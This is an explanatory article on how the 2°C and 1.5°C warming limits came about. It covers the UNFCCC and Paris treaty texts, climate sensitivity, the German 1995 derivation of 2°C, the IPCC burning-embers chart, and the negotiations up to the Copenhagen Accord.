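# How the 2°C and 1.5°C Targets Became the Measure of Climate Success

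## What do the 2°C and 1.5°C targets say?

The 2°C and 1.5°C targets are limits on how far the Earth's average surface temperature may rise above its level in the late nineteenth century. Governments wrote both into the Paris Agreement of December 2015, and they have since been the usual test of whether climate policy is working. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming by 2025 at 1.37°C, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C, and the recent rate of warming at 0.27°C per decade. Starting from 1.37°C in 2025, warming at that rate would reach 1.5°C in about five years and 2°C in a little over twenty.

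The governments that have joined the UN climate convention set the targets at their yearly meetings, called conferences of the parties (COPs). The first COP was held in Berlin in 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, has assessed published climate research for governments since 1988, but it did not set the targets.

### The two treaty texts

The older text is Article 2 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in New York in May 1992 and which entered into force in March 1994 (IPCC, 2007). In the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the aim is to stop the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air from rising and hold it at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means human-caused. The world has to reach that level over a period that lets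 ecosystems adapt naturally, does not threaten food production and allows economic development to continue sustainably.

The article gives no number and does not define "dangerous". Grammatically, its three conditions describe the time-frame rather than define that term, so they concern the pace of change at least as much as its final size. A forest that could adapt to two degrees of warming over a thousand years may fail to adapt to the same warming over eighty.

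Article 2.1(a) of the Paris Agreement sets one goal with two numbers. Governments aim to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels", and they make a weaker commitment to "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C".

The Paris Agreement kept the three conditions of 1992 but put them in different places. Food production reappears in Article 2.1(b), which is about adapting to climate change. Development is in the opening words of the article, and the integrity of ecosystems is in the preamble. Article 2.1(c), on directing finance towards low emissions, is new. The clause with the numbers limits only temperature and does not mention pace.

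That clause also leaves out a deadline and a required probability of success. It refers to "pre-industrial levels" without naming any years, and it doesn't specify whether one hot year counts as a breach or how many years an average should cover. Scientists have supplied most of the missing conventions, largely through the IPCC.

### From emissions to harm

A temperature limit sets a target for one step in a physical chain that runs from human activity to harm. Governments had already outlined this chain in the preamble to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC): human activity raises the concentration of greenhouse gases, the gases strengthen the natural greenhouse effect, and the surface and atmosphere warm, which may harm ecosystems and people. Forster and colleagues give current figures for most of these steps.

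The chain begins with the greenhouse gases people emit, which in 2024 were equivalent to 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This measure counts methane and the other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause comparable warming over a century. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry made up 38.6 billion tonnes of the total.

The IPCC found in its 2021 assessment that land and ocean had absorbed about 56% of human carbon dioxide emissions over the previous six decades. The rest accumulates in the air, raising the concentration that Article 2 refers to. That concentration was 410 parts per million in 2019 and 425.6 in 2025.

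A higher concentration traps more heat. Scientists call this extra heating radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Human activity had added 3.10 watts per square metre by 2025, relative to 1750. The planet warms in response and radiates more heat to space, until outgoing heat again matches incoming sunlight. Between 2013 and 2025 the Earth took in about 1.12 watts per square metre more than it gave out, and most of that surplus went into the ocean. Very roughly a third of the forcing has therefore yet to show up as surface warming.

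Rising temperatures lead to harm. The IPCC expects extreme daily rainfall to intensify by about 7% for each degree of global warming, and finds that every additional half degree brings a clearly discernible increase in heatwaves. These effects grow steadily, without a jump at either target. "1.5 C is not a cliff edge," Samantha Burgess of the European weather centre ECMWF told Insurance Journal (2026), adding that every fraction of a degree matters. How much people suffer from a given heatwave or flood also depends on where they live and how well they have prepared, which temperature measurements don't capture.

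A temperature limit is therefore one step before the harm governments wanted to avoid and several steps after the emissions they can control. Article 2 of the convention instead set a goal for greenhouse gas concentrations, judged by their effects. The Paris Agreement also has a goal near the start of the chain in Article 4.1, where governments aim to balance greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of this century.

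The position matters partly because other influences besides greenhouse gases affect temperature. Burning coal and oil also produces aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and cool the surface. Forster and colleagues' central estimate is that the main greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.6°C of warming by 2025, and that other human influences, chiefly aerosols, were offsetting part of it. The world would therefore already have exceeded a 1.5°C limit on warming from greenhouse gases, though it has not quite exceeded that limit on actual temperature.

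### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide in the air doubles, is the standard summary of how much warming follows from a given concentration. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Its previous assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate.

To a good approximation each doubling adds the same amount of warming, which gives a simple formula:

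warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here S is climate sensitivity, C is the concentration and C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration, about 279 parts per million on the IPCC's figures. Rearranging the formula gives the concentration that would eventually produce 2°C of warming if carbon dioxide were the only influence. This is about 443 parts per million with a sensitivity of 3°C, 486 with 2.5°C, and 395 with 4°C, a level the world has already passed. This crude calculation ignores methane, aerosols and the slow response of the ocean, but it shows that translating a temperature limit into a concentration requires choosing a value for S, and that the likely values give concentrations both above and below today's. Estimates of how much carbon dioxide people can still emit under a given limit depend on a related quantity, the warming that appears while emissions continue.

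Newer work has not moved the central estimate much. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) applied a relationship calibrated on climate models to the observed temperature record and estimated 3.0°C, with a 66% interval of 2.17 to 3.83°C. More data may not settle the question either. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) used simulated future measurements to estimate how quickly scientists could narrow the range. It found that they could determine the sensitivity by the end of the century if it is low, but that a high sensitivity, the more worrying case, would still be poorly constrained after another 80 years of observations.

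### What the thermometer measures

Research groups estimate global average temperature by combining readings of air temperature over land with readings of sea surface temperature and filling gaps in the data. They report the result as a change from a baseline. Some studies instead use air temperature over both land and sea. The IPCC judges that the changes calculated by the two methods differ by at most 10%.

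The baseline is usually the average surface temperature for 1850–1900, which MIT's *Why did the IPCC choose 2° C as the goal* puts at about 13.7°C. This period is used because it is the earliest with enough thermometers in enough places. It is not strictly pre-industrial, and Forster and colleagues note that a small amount of warming had probably occurred between 1750 and 1850. Estimates of past warming also change as methods improve. Better coverage and new datasets added about 0.1°C to the IPCC's 2021 estimate, a fifth of the difference between the two targets, and this increase reflected the revised data rather than further warming.

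The targets refer to average warming across the globe, and some places warm more than others. Land warms faster than ocean. Forster and colleagues found that in the decade to 2025, land was 1.81°C above the baseline and the ocean 1.03°C, which gives a global average of 1.26°C because water covers about 71% of the planet. The IPCC expects land to go on warming 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the ocean, so in a 2°C world the land would have warmed by roughly 2.5 to 2.8°C. The Arctic warms at more than twice the global rate. In some mid-latitude and semi-arid regions, the hottest days warm at 1.5 to 2 times the global rate, or by 3 to 4°C in a 2°C world. The same global average can also occur with different regional climates, and the glossary of the IPCC (2026) states that "There is no single 1.5°C warmer world".

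### Why one hot year does not count

Governments and scientists generally understand the Paris limits as limits on long-term average warming. The IPCC treats a warming level as crossed only when a 20-year average exceeds it. Natural variability can push any single year about a quarter of a degree above or below the trend. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, estimates that warming averaged 1.03°C from 2003 to 2022, with individual years ranging from 0.81 to 1.27°C.

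This was a technicality until single years started to pass the lower limit. Forster and colleagues put 2024 at 1.51°C, about 0.15°C above the human-caused level. In November 2026 the EU's Copernicus climate service called it virtually certain that 2026 would also exceed 1.5°C (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026). The UN weather agency's *State of the climate in 2026* (WMO, 2026) put the average for the first nine months at about 1.47°C. Part of the heat comes from a record El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific that releases heat from the ocean into the air. Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026) projected 1.52°C for 2026 and around 1.7°C for 2027, when the El Niño will have its largest effect. It also compared six temperature datasets, in which the odds of 2026 being warmer than 2024 ranged from under 20% to 97%.

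None of this means that long-term warming has reached 1.5°C. The Met Office's *2026 outlook* reports one WMO estimate of 1.37°C for 2015 to 2034, which combines ten years of observations with ten years of projections. The estimate includes projections because an average of the past 20 years would confirm a crossing only about ten years after it happened.

### A definition, a proxy and an outcome target

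An operational definition replaces an idea that is hard to define with a measurement that will count as meeting it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. One number can be both. A speed limit is an everyday example, and Maria Ivanova, a scholar of environmental policy, compares the temperature goal to one in comments to MIT.

A town that wants safe streets sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour because speed is easy to measure and slower cars do less damage. It cannot measure safety as a car goes by, and accident figures come too late for the people in them. The limit gives a police officer with a radar gun an operational definition of acceptable speed, but speed is still a proxy for safety. A driver can obey the limit and still be dangerous, for example by driving at 30 on ice or at 25 while looking at a phone.

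The temperature limits serve both as a definition of "dangerous interference" and as a proxy for harm. No instrument could detect "dangerous interference", but research groups can check their records for warming above 2°C. Governments did not declare in Article 2.1(a) that danger begins at either number, so the definition rests more on common use than on law. They were more explicit about the proxy. They ended the clause by "recognizing that this would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change", which justifies the limits by the harm they would reduce.

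The limits are also outcome targets, meaning that they specify a result but not how to achieve it. A law closing every coal plant by a fixed date, by contrast, would specify the method. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and Article 2.1(a) does not favour wind farms, nuclear power or forests over one another.

The comparison with driving is less apt here, because a driver controls the car and can read the speedometer at a glance. No government controls the global temperature, and each can plausibly blame the others if it rises too far. Ivanova points out that no court or police force exists to penalise a country that breaks its promise. The temperature reading also arrives years late, and its response to emissions cuts is hard to predict because climate sensitivity, one of the main quantities involved, is still uncertain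 by more than a degree.

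## Where did the 2°C figure come from?

The earliest known suggestion of 2°C as a limit is a remark in a paper about energy costs. *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus, 1975) used a computer model of the energy market to find the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide in the air below a ceiling. Nordhaus, a Yale economist, knew of nobody who had proposed such a ceiling. He had to base it on the climate rather than on toxicity, because carbon dioxide does not poison people until it reaches about 20,000 parts per million, some sixty times the level in 1975.

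Nordhaus argued that, as a first approximation, the effects of carbon dioxide should stay well within the normal range of long-term climatic variation. Past climates had differed by about 5°C, and the climate of the 1970s was already near the warm end. Further warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the world outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years. Nordhaus measured this warming from 1970s temperatures, which were already a little above the pre-industrial baseline that governments use now.

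The model instead used a doubling of carbon dioxide as its limit. Studies at the time estimated that a doubling would cause 0.6 to 2.4°C of warming, roughly one to four times the variation of the previous hundred years. Nordhaus also thought that a mistake could be reversed, because concentrations would gradually fall once people stopped burning fossil fuels, and people could remove carbon dioxide from the air if the damage turned out worse than expected. With this limit, the model required no emissions cuts until the 25-year period centred on 2020, and the total cost was about 0.05% of world output.

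Nordhaus called the standards "extremely tentative" and the way of setting them "deeply unsatisfactory", in both theory and evidence. They were rough guesses, and he was not certain that he had judged even the direction of the desired change correctly. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) points out that the remark was tangential, but Nordhaus made it in two papers, and the second, from 1977, included a projection of global temperature. Oppenheimer and Petsonk's *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* describes a further version from 1979. By then the limit was 2°C alone, measured against the warmest sustained temperatures of the Holocene, the twelve thousand years or so since the last ice age. Nordhaus still called the number deeply unsatisfactory.

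### Limits from forests, coasts and reefs

A second line of argument started from what living things could tolerate. After a 1985 conference at Villach in Austria, its three international sponsors, among them the UN Environment Programme, set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Its experts met again at Villach and then at Bellagio in Italy in the autumn of 1987, and proposed limiting the rate of warming to 0.1°C per decade. Oppenheimer and Petsonk trace this figure to how forests were expected to respond to warming and coastlines to rising seas. The experts reasoned that people and ecosystems both cope better with slow change, and that ecosystems can adjust much less than people can.

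A ceiling on total warming followed in 1990. *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, eds., 1990), a report for the Advisory Group published by the Stockholm Environment Institute, gave two temperature limits. The contributors agreed on them at a workshop in Rotterdam that April, after considering a wider set of impacts that included damage to coral reefs. They warned that warming beyond 1°C "may elicit rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and extensive damage to ecosystems, and set the higher limit, 2°C, to avoid the worst effects.

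The institute now describes the report as the key source of the 2°C target, but the target was only half of what the report recommended. It also called for governments to review the targets periodically and adjust them, because the science was so uncertain.

In 1991 Pier Vellinga, who had worked on climate policy for the Dutch government, and Rob Swart, the report's co-editor, arranged the two limits as a traffic light. Warming up to 1°C was green, from 1 to 2°C amber, and above 2°C red. Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, counts this scheme among the target's roots. The scheme kept both numbers, but the line between amber and red understandably came to attract more attention than the one between green and amber.

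Dutch officials took up the Advisory Group's concern with the pace of warming. At a ministerial conference in Noordwijk in 1989, they won agreement on nearly the same conditions for ecosystems and food production that negotiators wrote into Article 2 of the climate convention three years later. Also in 1989, a commission of the German parliament proposed cutting fossil-fuel use by 80% by 2050 to avoid warming of one to two degrees.

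### The German calculation of 1995

The most explicit derivation of 2°C came from the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of natural and social scientists that advises the German government. The Council published *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a scenario for deriving global emission cuts, just before the first COP opened in Berlin.

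In what it called a thought experiment, the Council first decided how much climate change people and nature could bear, then calculated which emissions would keep the climate within those bounds. Most climate projections of the time worked in the other direction, from assumptions about population and growth to emissions and then to warming.

It began with two principles, the preservation of Creation and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. To turn the first into numbers, the Council looked at recent geological history. Global average temperature had fallen to 10.4°C in the last ice age and had reached 16.1°C in the Eemian, the warm period before it. Today's ecosystems took shape within that range, and the Council expected drastic changes in them if the climate left it. It then added half a degree at each end:

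lowest tolerable temperature = 10.4 − 0.5 = 9.9°C

highest tolerable temperature = 16.1 + 0.5 = 16.6°C

The Council put the temperature in 1995 at 15.3°C, which left room for another 1.3°C of warming before its limit of 16.6°C. The 2°C figure comes from measuring from the pre-industrial climate instead. *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 1999) set out the calculation in English, using a pre-industrial temperature of 14.6°C, exactly 2.0°C below the limit.

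The two extreme temperatures are evidence, but both came from a single 1987 publication, and absolute temperatures are hard to determine even for the recent past. MIT gives a pre-industrial figure of 13.7°C, almost a degree lower than the one used here. From that baseline, a ceiling of 16.6°C would allow 2.9°C of warming. The 2.0°C result therefore holds only if all the temperatures come from the same scale.

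The half degree is pure judgement. The Council explained it as a precaution, an odd word for a step that loosened the limit at the warm end, and said that it had drawn the range as generously as possible. Without the margin, the same subtraction gives 1.5°C. (The later campaign for a 1.5°C limit had other grounds.)

Newer estimates of the Eemian also shift the result. In 2021 the IPCC found that the period was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, repeats the sum with the bottom of that range and concludes that the method now gives a limit of 1°C. The middle of the range gives 1.5°C and the top gives the original 2°C, so the update is better evidence that the method is imprecise than that the right answer is 1°C.

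### A limit on speed

The Council derived a limit on the rate of warming from its second principle, avoiding unreasonable costs. Economists thought climate costs of 3 to 5% of world output would seriously disrupt society, and the Council set its ceiling for these costs at 5%. For comparison, West Germany was transferring about 5% of national output to the former East each year.

Most published estimates put the damage from doubled carbon dioxide much lower, at 1 to 2% of world output. The Council associated a doubling over the following century with warming of about 0.2°C per decade. The estimates left out droughts, floods and storms, and the ways environmental problems make one another worse, so the Council judged that warming at this rate might already cost the full 5%.

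No calculation connects the 1 to 2% with the 5%. In an annex, the Council admitted that its assumptions about damage were an educated guess, especially the link between 0.2°C per decade and the cost ceiling. Its fallback argument, from ecology, was hardly better supported. Ecosystems would probably have trouble adapting to more than 0.1°C per decade, the same figure the Advisory Group had proposed, but the Council simply assumed they were twice as resilient as usually thought.

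It also assumed that adaptation becomes harder as the ceiling approaches. In its formula, costs rise with the square of the warming rate. Within a degree of the ceiling, they also rise in inverse proportion to the distance left. Setting the cost at 5% gives the fastest tolerable warming for a global temperature T:

up to 15.6°C: 0.2°C per decade

from 15.6 to 16.6°C: 0.2 × √(16.6 − T) °C per decade

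The permitted rate of warming falls to 0.1°C per decade at 16.35°C and to zero at 16.6°C. The Council put the actual rate in 1995 at about 0.07°C per decade, well within the limit. Forster and colleagues report 1.37°C of human-caused warming for 2025, which corresponds to about 16.0°C on the Council's scale. At that temperature the formula permits roughly 0.16°C per decade, but the current rate is 0.27°C. By the Council's test, the climate has already left the tolerable range, even though it is still more than half a degree below the ceiling.

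### Working back to emissions

The remaining step was to find the emissions that would keep the climate inside these limits. The Council used a simple model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, which follows the carbon people emit, the concentration in the air and the resulting temperature. Once everything has settled, the equations that Petschel-Held and colleagues published reduce to a short formula for the concentration:

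concentration = 290 × e^(0.195 × warming)

For 2°C of warming, this gives 429 parts per million. People could emit about 1,975 billion tonnes of carbon in total before concentrations settled at that level, because in this model the ocean eventually absorbs around 85% of the emissions. They had emitted 426 billion tonnes by 1995, which left about 1,550 billion. The Council's own figure was just under 1,600 billion, though the Council acknowledged that other plausible settings could raise this to 2,000 billion.

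The ocean absorbs carbon slowly, so most of that allowance would become available only after centuries. The Council found that about 800 billion tonnes could be emitted over the next 200 years and compared two ways of doing so. In the first, emissions would keep growing for a little under 30 years, then have to drop by about 40% within a few years. In the second, they would begin to fall after about five years, by just under 1% a year until 2155 and more slowly after that. The first path would allow only 2% more carbon over the two centuries, and the Council thought the world economy could not manage such a sudden drop. Both paths required emissions to fall almost to zero eventually.

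This part of the derivation relies the most on physics, but it still involved choices. The model covered only carbon dioxide, so the Council described the resulting cuts as a minimum. The two halves of the derivation also assumed different climate sensitivities. Petschel-Held and colleagues matched 0.2°C per decade to a doubling of carbon dioxide by using a sensitivity of 2°C, which they acknowledged was near the bottom of the IPCC's range. The equations for the concentration imply a sensitivity of about 3.5°C.

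Petschel-Held and colleagues developed the exercise into a general method, the tolerable windows approach. Its users set limits to rule out outcomes they refuse to accept, such as too little food per person or emission cuts that are too expensive, and then use a model to find the policies that respect every limit. Cost-benefit analysis requires putting a monetary value on every outcome, including the loss of species and human lives. The windows approach avoids that, but somebody still has to choose the limits.

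They acknowledged that the discussion behind the 1995 window "cannot be a purely scientific one" and had involved value judgements and ad hoc assumptions. They also conceded that a fixed limit fits standard economic reasoning only if damage rises extremely fast just beyond it.

### 2°C and 550 parts per million

In June 1996, the environment ministers of the European Union were the first political body to endorse the 2°C limit. They declared that "global average temperatures should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level", as Carbon Brief quotes them, and that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million should therefore guide efforts to cut emissions. Angela Merkel, who had represented Germany at the Berlin conference the year before, was one of the ministers.

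The two numbers were a poor match. A concentration of 550 parts per million is almost double the pre-industrial level, so it leads to about 2°C of warming only if climate sensitivity is about 2°C. At the IPCC's current best estimate of sensitivity, it would eventually warm the planet by 2.9°C, and at the low end of the likely range by more than 2.4°C. Methane and the other greenhouse gases would add to that. Oppenheimer and Petsonk describe the European figure as covering all greenhouse gases, expressed as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. That would allow less carbon dioxide but would not bring the warming down to 2°C.

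Later estimates of the right concentration were well below 550 parts per million. Legal Planet's *Climate stabilization targets* (2010) reports that a US expert committee put it at about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, with a range of 370 to 540. The answer also depends on how certain one wants to be of staying below the limit. *Setting a long term climate objective*, from the British think tank IPPR, uses an 80% chance of staying below 2°C and arrives at a long-run concentration of about 400 parts per million for all greenhouse gases, or about 360 for carbon dioxide alone.

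The ministers could have seen the problem at the time, because the German model had already implied a limit of 429 ppm. A likelier explanation for 550 ppm is habit. Climate scientists had long used a doubling of carbon dioxide, to about 550 ppm, as their standard test case. Nordhaus had paired a doubling with a limit of about 2°C when a doubling was estimated to cause no more than 2.4°C of warming. As estimates of that warming settled higher, the two limits became incompatible, and governments kept the temperature limit.

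### One origin or several?

Pielke traces the Paris Agreement's 2°C directly to the German statement of 1995. The timing fits, because European ministers, including Germany's environment minister, endorsed the number fifteen months later. The German Council had also calculated a temperature from a stated principle, and emissions from that temperature, which earlier proposals had not done.

This does not explain where the number itself came from. The German parliamentary commission had named one to two degrees in 1989, the Stockholm report had recommended 2°C as its upper limit in 1990, and Oppenheimer and Petsonk list a Dutch research programme that was working with 2°C in 1994. The Council's members almost certainly knew of a figure so current in German politics. Nothing in their statement suggests that they chose the half-degree margin to reach 2°C, but it is reasonable to suspect this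 because the margin was generous and round and produced a familiar round number.

The view at the other extreme is that 2°C has no clear origin and circulated until people took it for a scientific finding. Randalls gives a milder version, in which the target grew out of rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, call the target a political consensus on what policymakers of the time considered achievable and tolerable.

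Randalls's account fits the documents best, though "no clear origin" is too strong. The proposals have dates and named authors, and they rest on two identifiable arguments. Nordhaus and the German Council both wanted to keep the climate within its past natural range. The Advisory Group reasoned from damage to ecosystems, and the Council also drew on that argument when it limited the rate of warming. None of them gave a strong reason for choosing 2°C over a nearby value. Nordhaus had written "2 or 3", the parliamentary commission 1 to 2, and the Stockholm report 1 or 2, while the Council would have reached 1.5 without its margin. Two was the only whole number consistent with all of these proposals, which may be much of the reason it survived.

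## Why did governments agree on a temperature and not on emissions or concentrations?

European ministers paired their 2°C limit with an atmospheric concentration in 1996, and a year later governments agreed on an emissions treaty. By the end of 2010, governments had formally adopted a maximum global temperature rise, but no global figure for the emissions or concentrations that would produce it.

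### Four possible goals

Governments could have set a goal for emissions, concentrations, temperature or energy efficiency, and each would have asked something different of them.

An emissions goal specifies a percentage cut and a year. Governments have more control over emissions than over concentrations or temperature, and others can check the result soon after the deadline. Such a goal also makes clear who has to give something up. In 2009 the G8, a group of rich countries and Russia, proposed halving global emissions by 2050 and cutting their own by 80%. If rich and developing countries each emitted 50 units in the base year, the world could emit 50 units in 2050. Rich countries would emit 10 of those, leaving 40 for developing countries. The proposal contained no target for developing countries, but they would have to emit a fifth less than in the base year while their economies grew.

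A concentration goal, such as 450 parts per million (ppm), limits how much greenhouse gas the whole world can add to the air, without dividing that amount among countries. According to *2°C*, a study of how the target spread (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011), climate scientists found concentration the natural measure. Concentrations are easy to measure and nearly the same everywhere, and researchers can calculate them from emissions and use them to estimate warming.

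A temperature goal is looser than an emissions or concentration goal because climate sensitivity is uncertain. Two governments can both accept 2°C and still disagree by 100 ppm about the concentration it requires.

China suggested an energy efficiency goal, though the evidence for this is one interview that Cointe and colleagues cite. Such a goal would limit the energy a country uses per unit of output, so a growing economy could keep increasing its emissions. If output grows by 8% a year and energy per unit falls by 4%, total energy use still rises by nearly 4%. The idea got little support, partly because the poorest and most vulnerable developing countries were asking for a stricter temperature limit.

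### Kyoto's short-term targets

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments chose emissions targets, but only for industrialised countries and only up to 2012. Cointe and colleagues attribute these limits to what was economically and politically feasible. A government can make a believable promise about the next few years, but a promise about 2050 commits politicians who aren't yet in office, in an economy nobody can foresee. The longest-term political programme that Cointe and colleagues could find for comparison, the UN's Millennium Development Goals, covered 15 years.

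The negotiators kept the unquantified aim in Article 2 of the convention as their long-term goal. Vellinga and Swart, who devised the traffic-light scheme, had argued that a climate strategy needs a goal, a route and a start. Kyoto was only a start. Its targets covered a minority of the convention's members, and those members' share of world emissions was falling. Without an agreed end point, it was also hard to judge whether the targets were strict enough.

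### The burning embers

While negotiators worked on implementing the Kyoto Protocol, governments asked the IPCC what science could contribute to deciding when interference with the climate becomes "dangerous". Watson, Albritton and colleagues (2001), in *Climate Change 2001*, replied that research could supply evidence, but that the decision was a political value judgement and its basis would vary between regions. They also summarised five "reasons for concern" that a team of IPCC scientists had drawn up for a report on climate impacts that year: threatened ecosystems and communities, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and large abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

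The team that drew up the five reasons also charted them, giving each a bar that shades from white through yellow to red as the world warms. They called the chart the "burning embers". *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, explains that the chart used temperature as its scale because studies of climate impacts could be related to global average temperature, which could in turn be related to greenhouse gas concentrations. But different studies reached the same warming at different dates, so the chart could not show that slower warming leaves more time to adapt.

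The scientists decided where to place the colours by discussion and did not document the process systematically. Mahony and Hulme (2012), in *The Colour of Risk*, interviewed 11 scientists who worked on the chart or its successors. Little research on impacts existed at the time, so the team had to use personal judgement about where each bar changed colour. An early design ran from green to red, like a traffic light, but the team dropped green because it might suggest that some warming was safe.

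Most of the chart's bars turned red at about 2°C, which made that figure a serious candidate for the danger threshold. But the chart measured warming from 1990. Cointe and colleagues put the warming before then at about 0.6°C, so most of the bars turned red nearer 2.6°C on the scale European ministers were using.

The scientists cautioned that they did not intend to define absolute thresholds, but others derived thresholds from their diagram. In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider read off the temperature at which each of its five bars turned red, although the judgements behind the bars were less precise than these readings. They treated the readings as a probability distribution for "dangerous" warming and calculated that climate policy could reduce the chance of reaching it from about 45% to almost zero.

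An updated chart, with the red starting at a lower temperature, was ready for the IPCC's 2007 report. Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, said that four governments accepted the text but refused the figure, apparently because it was "too much of a judgment". Grist names the main opponents as the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Mahony and Hulme add that time was short and that some senior IPCC scientists also objected. The chart was indeed a judgement, but so was the text that the same governments had approved. The scientists published the chart in a journal in 2009. As *Threshold, budget and deadline* points out, the IPCC never explicitly prescribed 2°C, but its chart did much to establish the idea that a temperature threshold existed.

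### From Europe's proposal to the Bali plan

European leaders returned to the 2°C target in March 2005, after hardly mentioning it for almost ten years. The timing came from the Kyoto Protocol, whose members had to start considering the next round of commitments by 2005, seven years before the first round ended, according to a briefing carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

Later that year governments opened a non-binding dialogue on long-term action. The EU proposed 2°C there several times but remained isolated. Only the small island states responded to the proposal, and they objected that 2°C was too high.

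The dialogue did persuade governments that they needed some long-term goal. At the Bali COP in December 2007, they gave themselves two years to agree on a "shared vision", including a global goal for reducing emissions, but they failed to agree on an emissions goal.

The IPCC's 2007 assessment provided much of the material. One of its tables listed groups of scenarios and gave each group's final concentration, the year emissions would peak, the change in emissions by 2050 and the eventual warming. In the strictest group, warming would reach 2 to 2.4°C. If climate sensitivity matched the IPCC's best estimate, limiting warming to 2°C would require emissions to peak within ten years and all greenhouse gases to be held to the equivalent of about 450 ppm of carbon dioxide.

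Another table divided the effort between countries, with percentage cuts for industrialised countries and a verbal description for the rest. The EU based a proposal on it, under which industrialised countries would cut emissions by 25 to 40% from 1990 levels by 2020, and developing countries would hold theirs 15 to 30% below what they would otherwise have been. The range for developing countries came from a research paper that circulated at the 2008 talks in Poznań.

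Cointe and colleagues think that negotiators came to treat the columns of such tables as mechanically linked, so a government that accepted the entry in one column would more or less automatically accept the others in the same row. The link held only for a given climate sensitivity and a given risk of failure, and negotiators tended to leave out the probabilities.

### Why 550 ppm became 450 ppm

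The carbon dioxide concentration associated with 2°C fell by about 100 ppm between 1996 and 2001, while the temperature limit stayed the same. In 1996 the ministers had written of 550 ppm of carbon dioxide. By 2001 the IPCC was describing their 2°C limit as roughly equal to 550 ppm for all greenhouse gases together, or 450 ppm for carbon dioxide alone.

The 550 ppm figure was then abandoned as well. By 2005 researchers gave that level, counting all greenhouse gases, at best a one-in-six chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The usual figure became 450 ppm, which offered about an even chance. In a table published by the UNFCCC, the climate scientist Malte Meinshausen estimated that staying below 2°C becomes "likely" only at around 400 ppm.

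Even a fixed concentration did not determine how much emissions had to fall. According to a European Commission staff paper (2007), staying "well below" 550 ppm would require cutting global emissions by at least 15%, and perhaps as much as 50%, between 1990 and 2050.

There were also good reasons to change the 2°C limit itself. New research found serious harm at warming well below 2°C, which supported a lower limit, while rising emissions made even 2°C look unrealistic. Cointe and colleagues describe the target as both too lax and too ambitious. They argue that it survived because it was already so well established that people revised its meaning instead of changing the temperature.

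This has some merit. If governments care about warming more than about gases, they should keep the temperature fixed and change the concentration when the science changes. But it also meant that a government that had endorsed 2°C in 1996 was now committed to a much harder task without making any new decision. Few governments protested, which may be a sign of how lightly they took the commitment.

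### L'Aquila, Copenhagen and Cancún

The large developing countries accepted 2°C in July 2009 at L'Aquila in Italy. On 8 July the G8 leaders recognised "the broad scientific view" that warming should not exceed 2°C, in a statement reproduced by Grist (2009). They also proposed halving global emissions by 2050. The next day they met the other members of the Major Economies Forum, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa. This larger group endorsed the temperature limit but left out the emissions goal.

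China and India had opposed any mention of the goal of halving CO2 emissions by 2050. According to the Reuters report in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Major Nations Drop Goal of Halving C02 by 2050*, they wanted rich countries to first commit to deep cuts by 2020 and plan short-term finance for countries already suffering from climate change. Developing countries asked for a 40% cut, as Common Dreams (2009) reported, but the G8 leaders offered no target for 2020.

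Developed and developing countries were each waiting for the other to act. In the Los Angeles Times' *Climate Impasse Leaves Nations Mired*, Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton climate scientist, said that China would do nothing until developed countries signalled that they would act. Dirk Forrister, a former climate adviser to President Clinton, said that the US Senate would not accept anything until developing countries took serious action.

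In the White House's *Declaration of the Leaders* (2009), the forum's members promised to identify a global emissions goal for 2050 before the Copenhagen COP that December, but they didn't. Early drafts at Copenhagen contained a 50% cut from 1990 levels by 2050, and negotiators had expected to add a goal for 2020. Inside Climate News' *Highlights from the Proposed 'Copenhagen Accord' on Climate Change* (2009) reports that the final text had neither.

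The UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) kept the 2°C limit and a call for emissions to peak "as soon as possible", along with two blank tables. Industrialised countries were to enter their own targets for 2020 in one, and developing countries their planned actions in the other, by the end of January 2010. The negotiators did agree on other numbers, including a promise of nearly $30 billion in aid for 2010 to 2012 and a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020.

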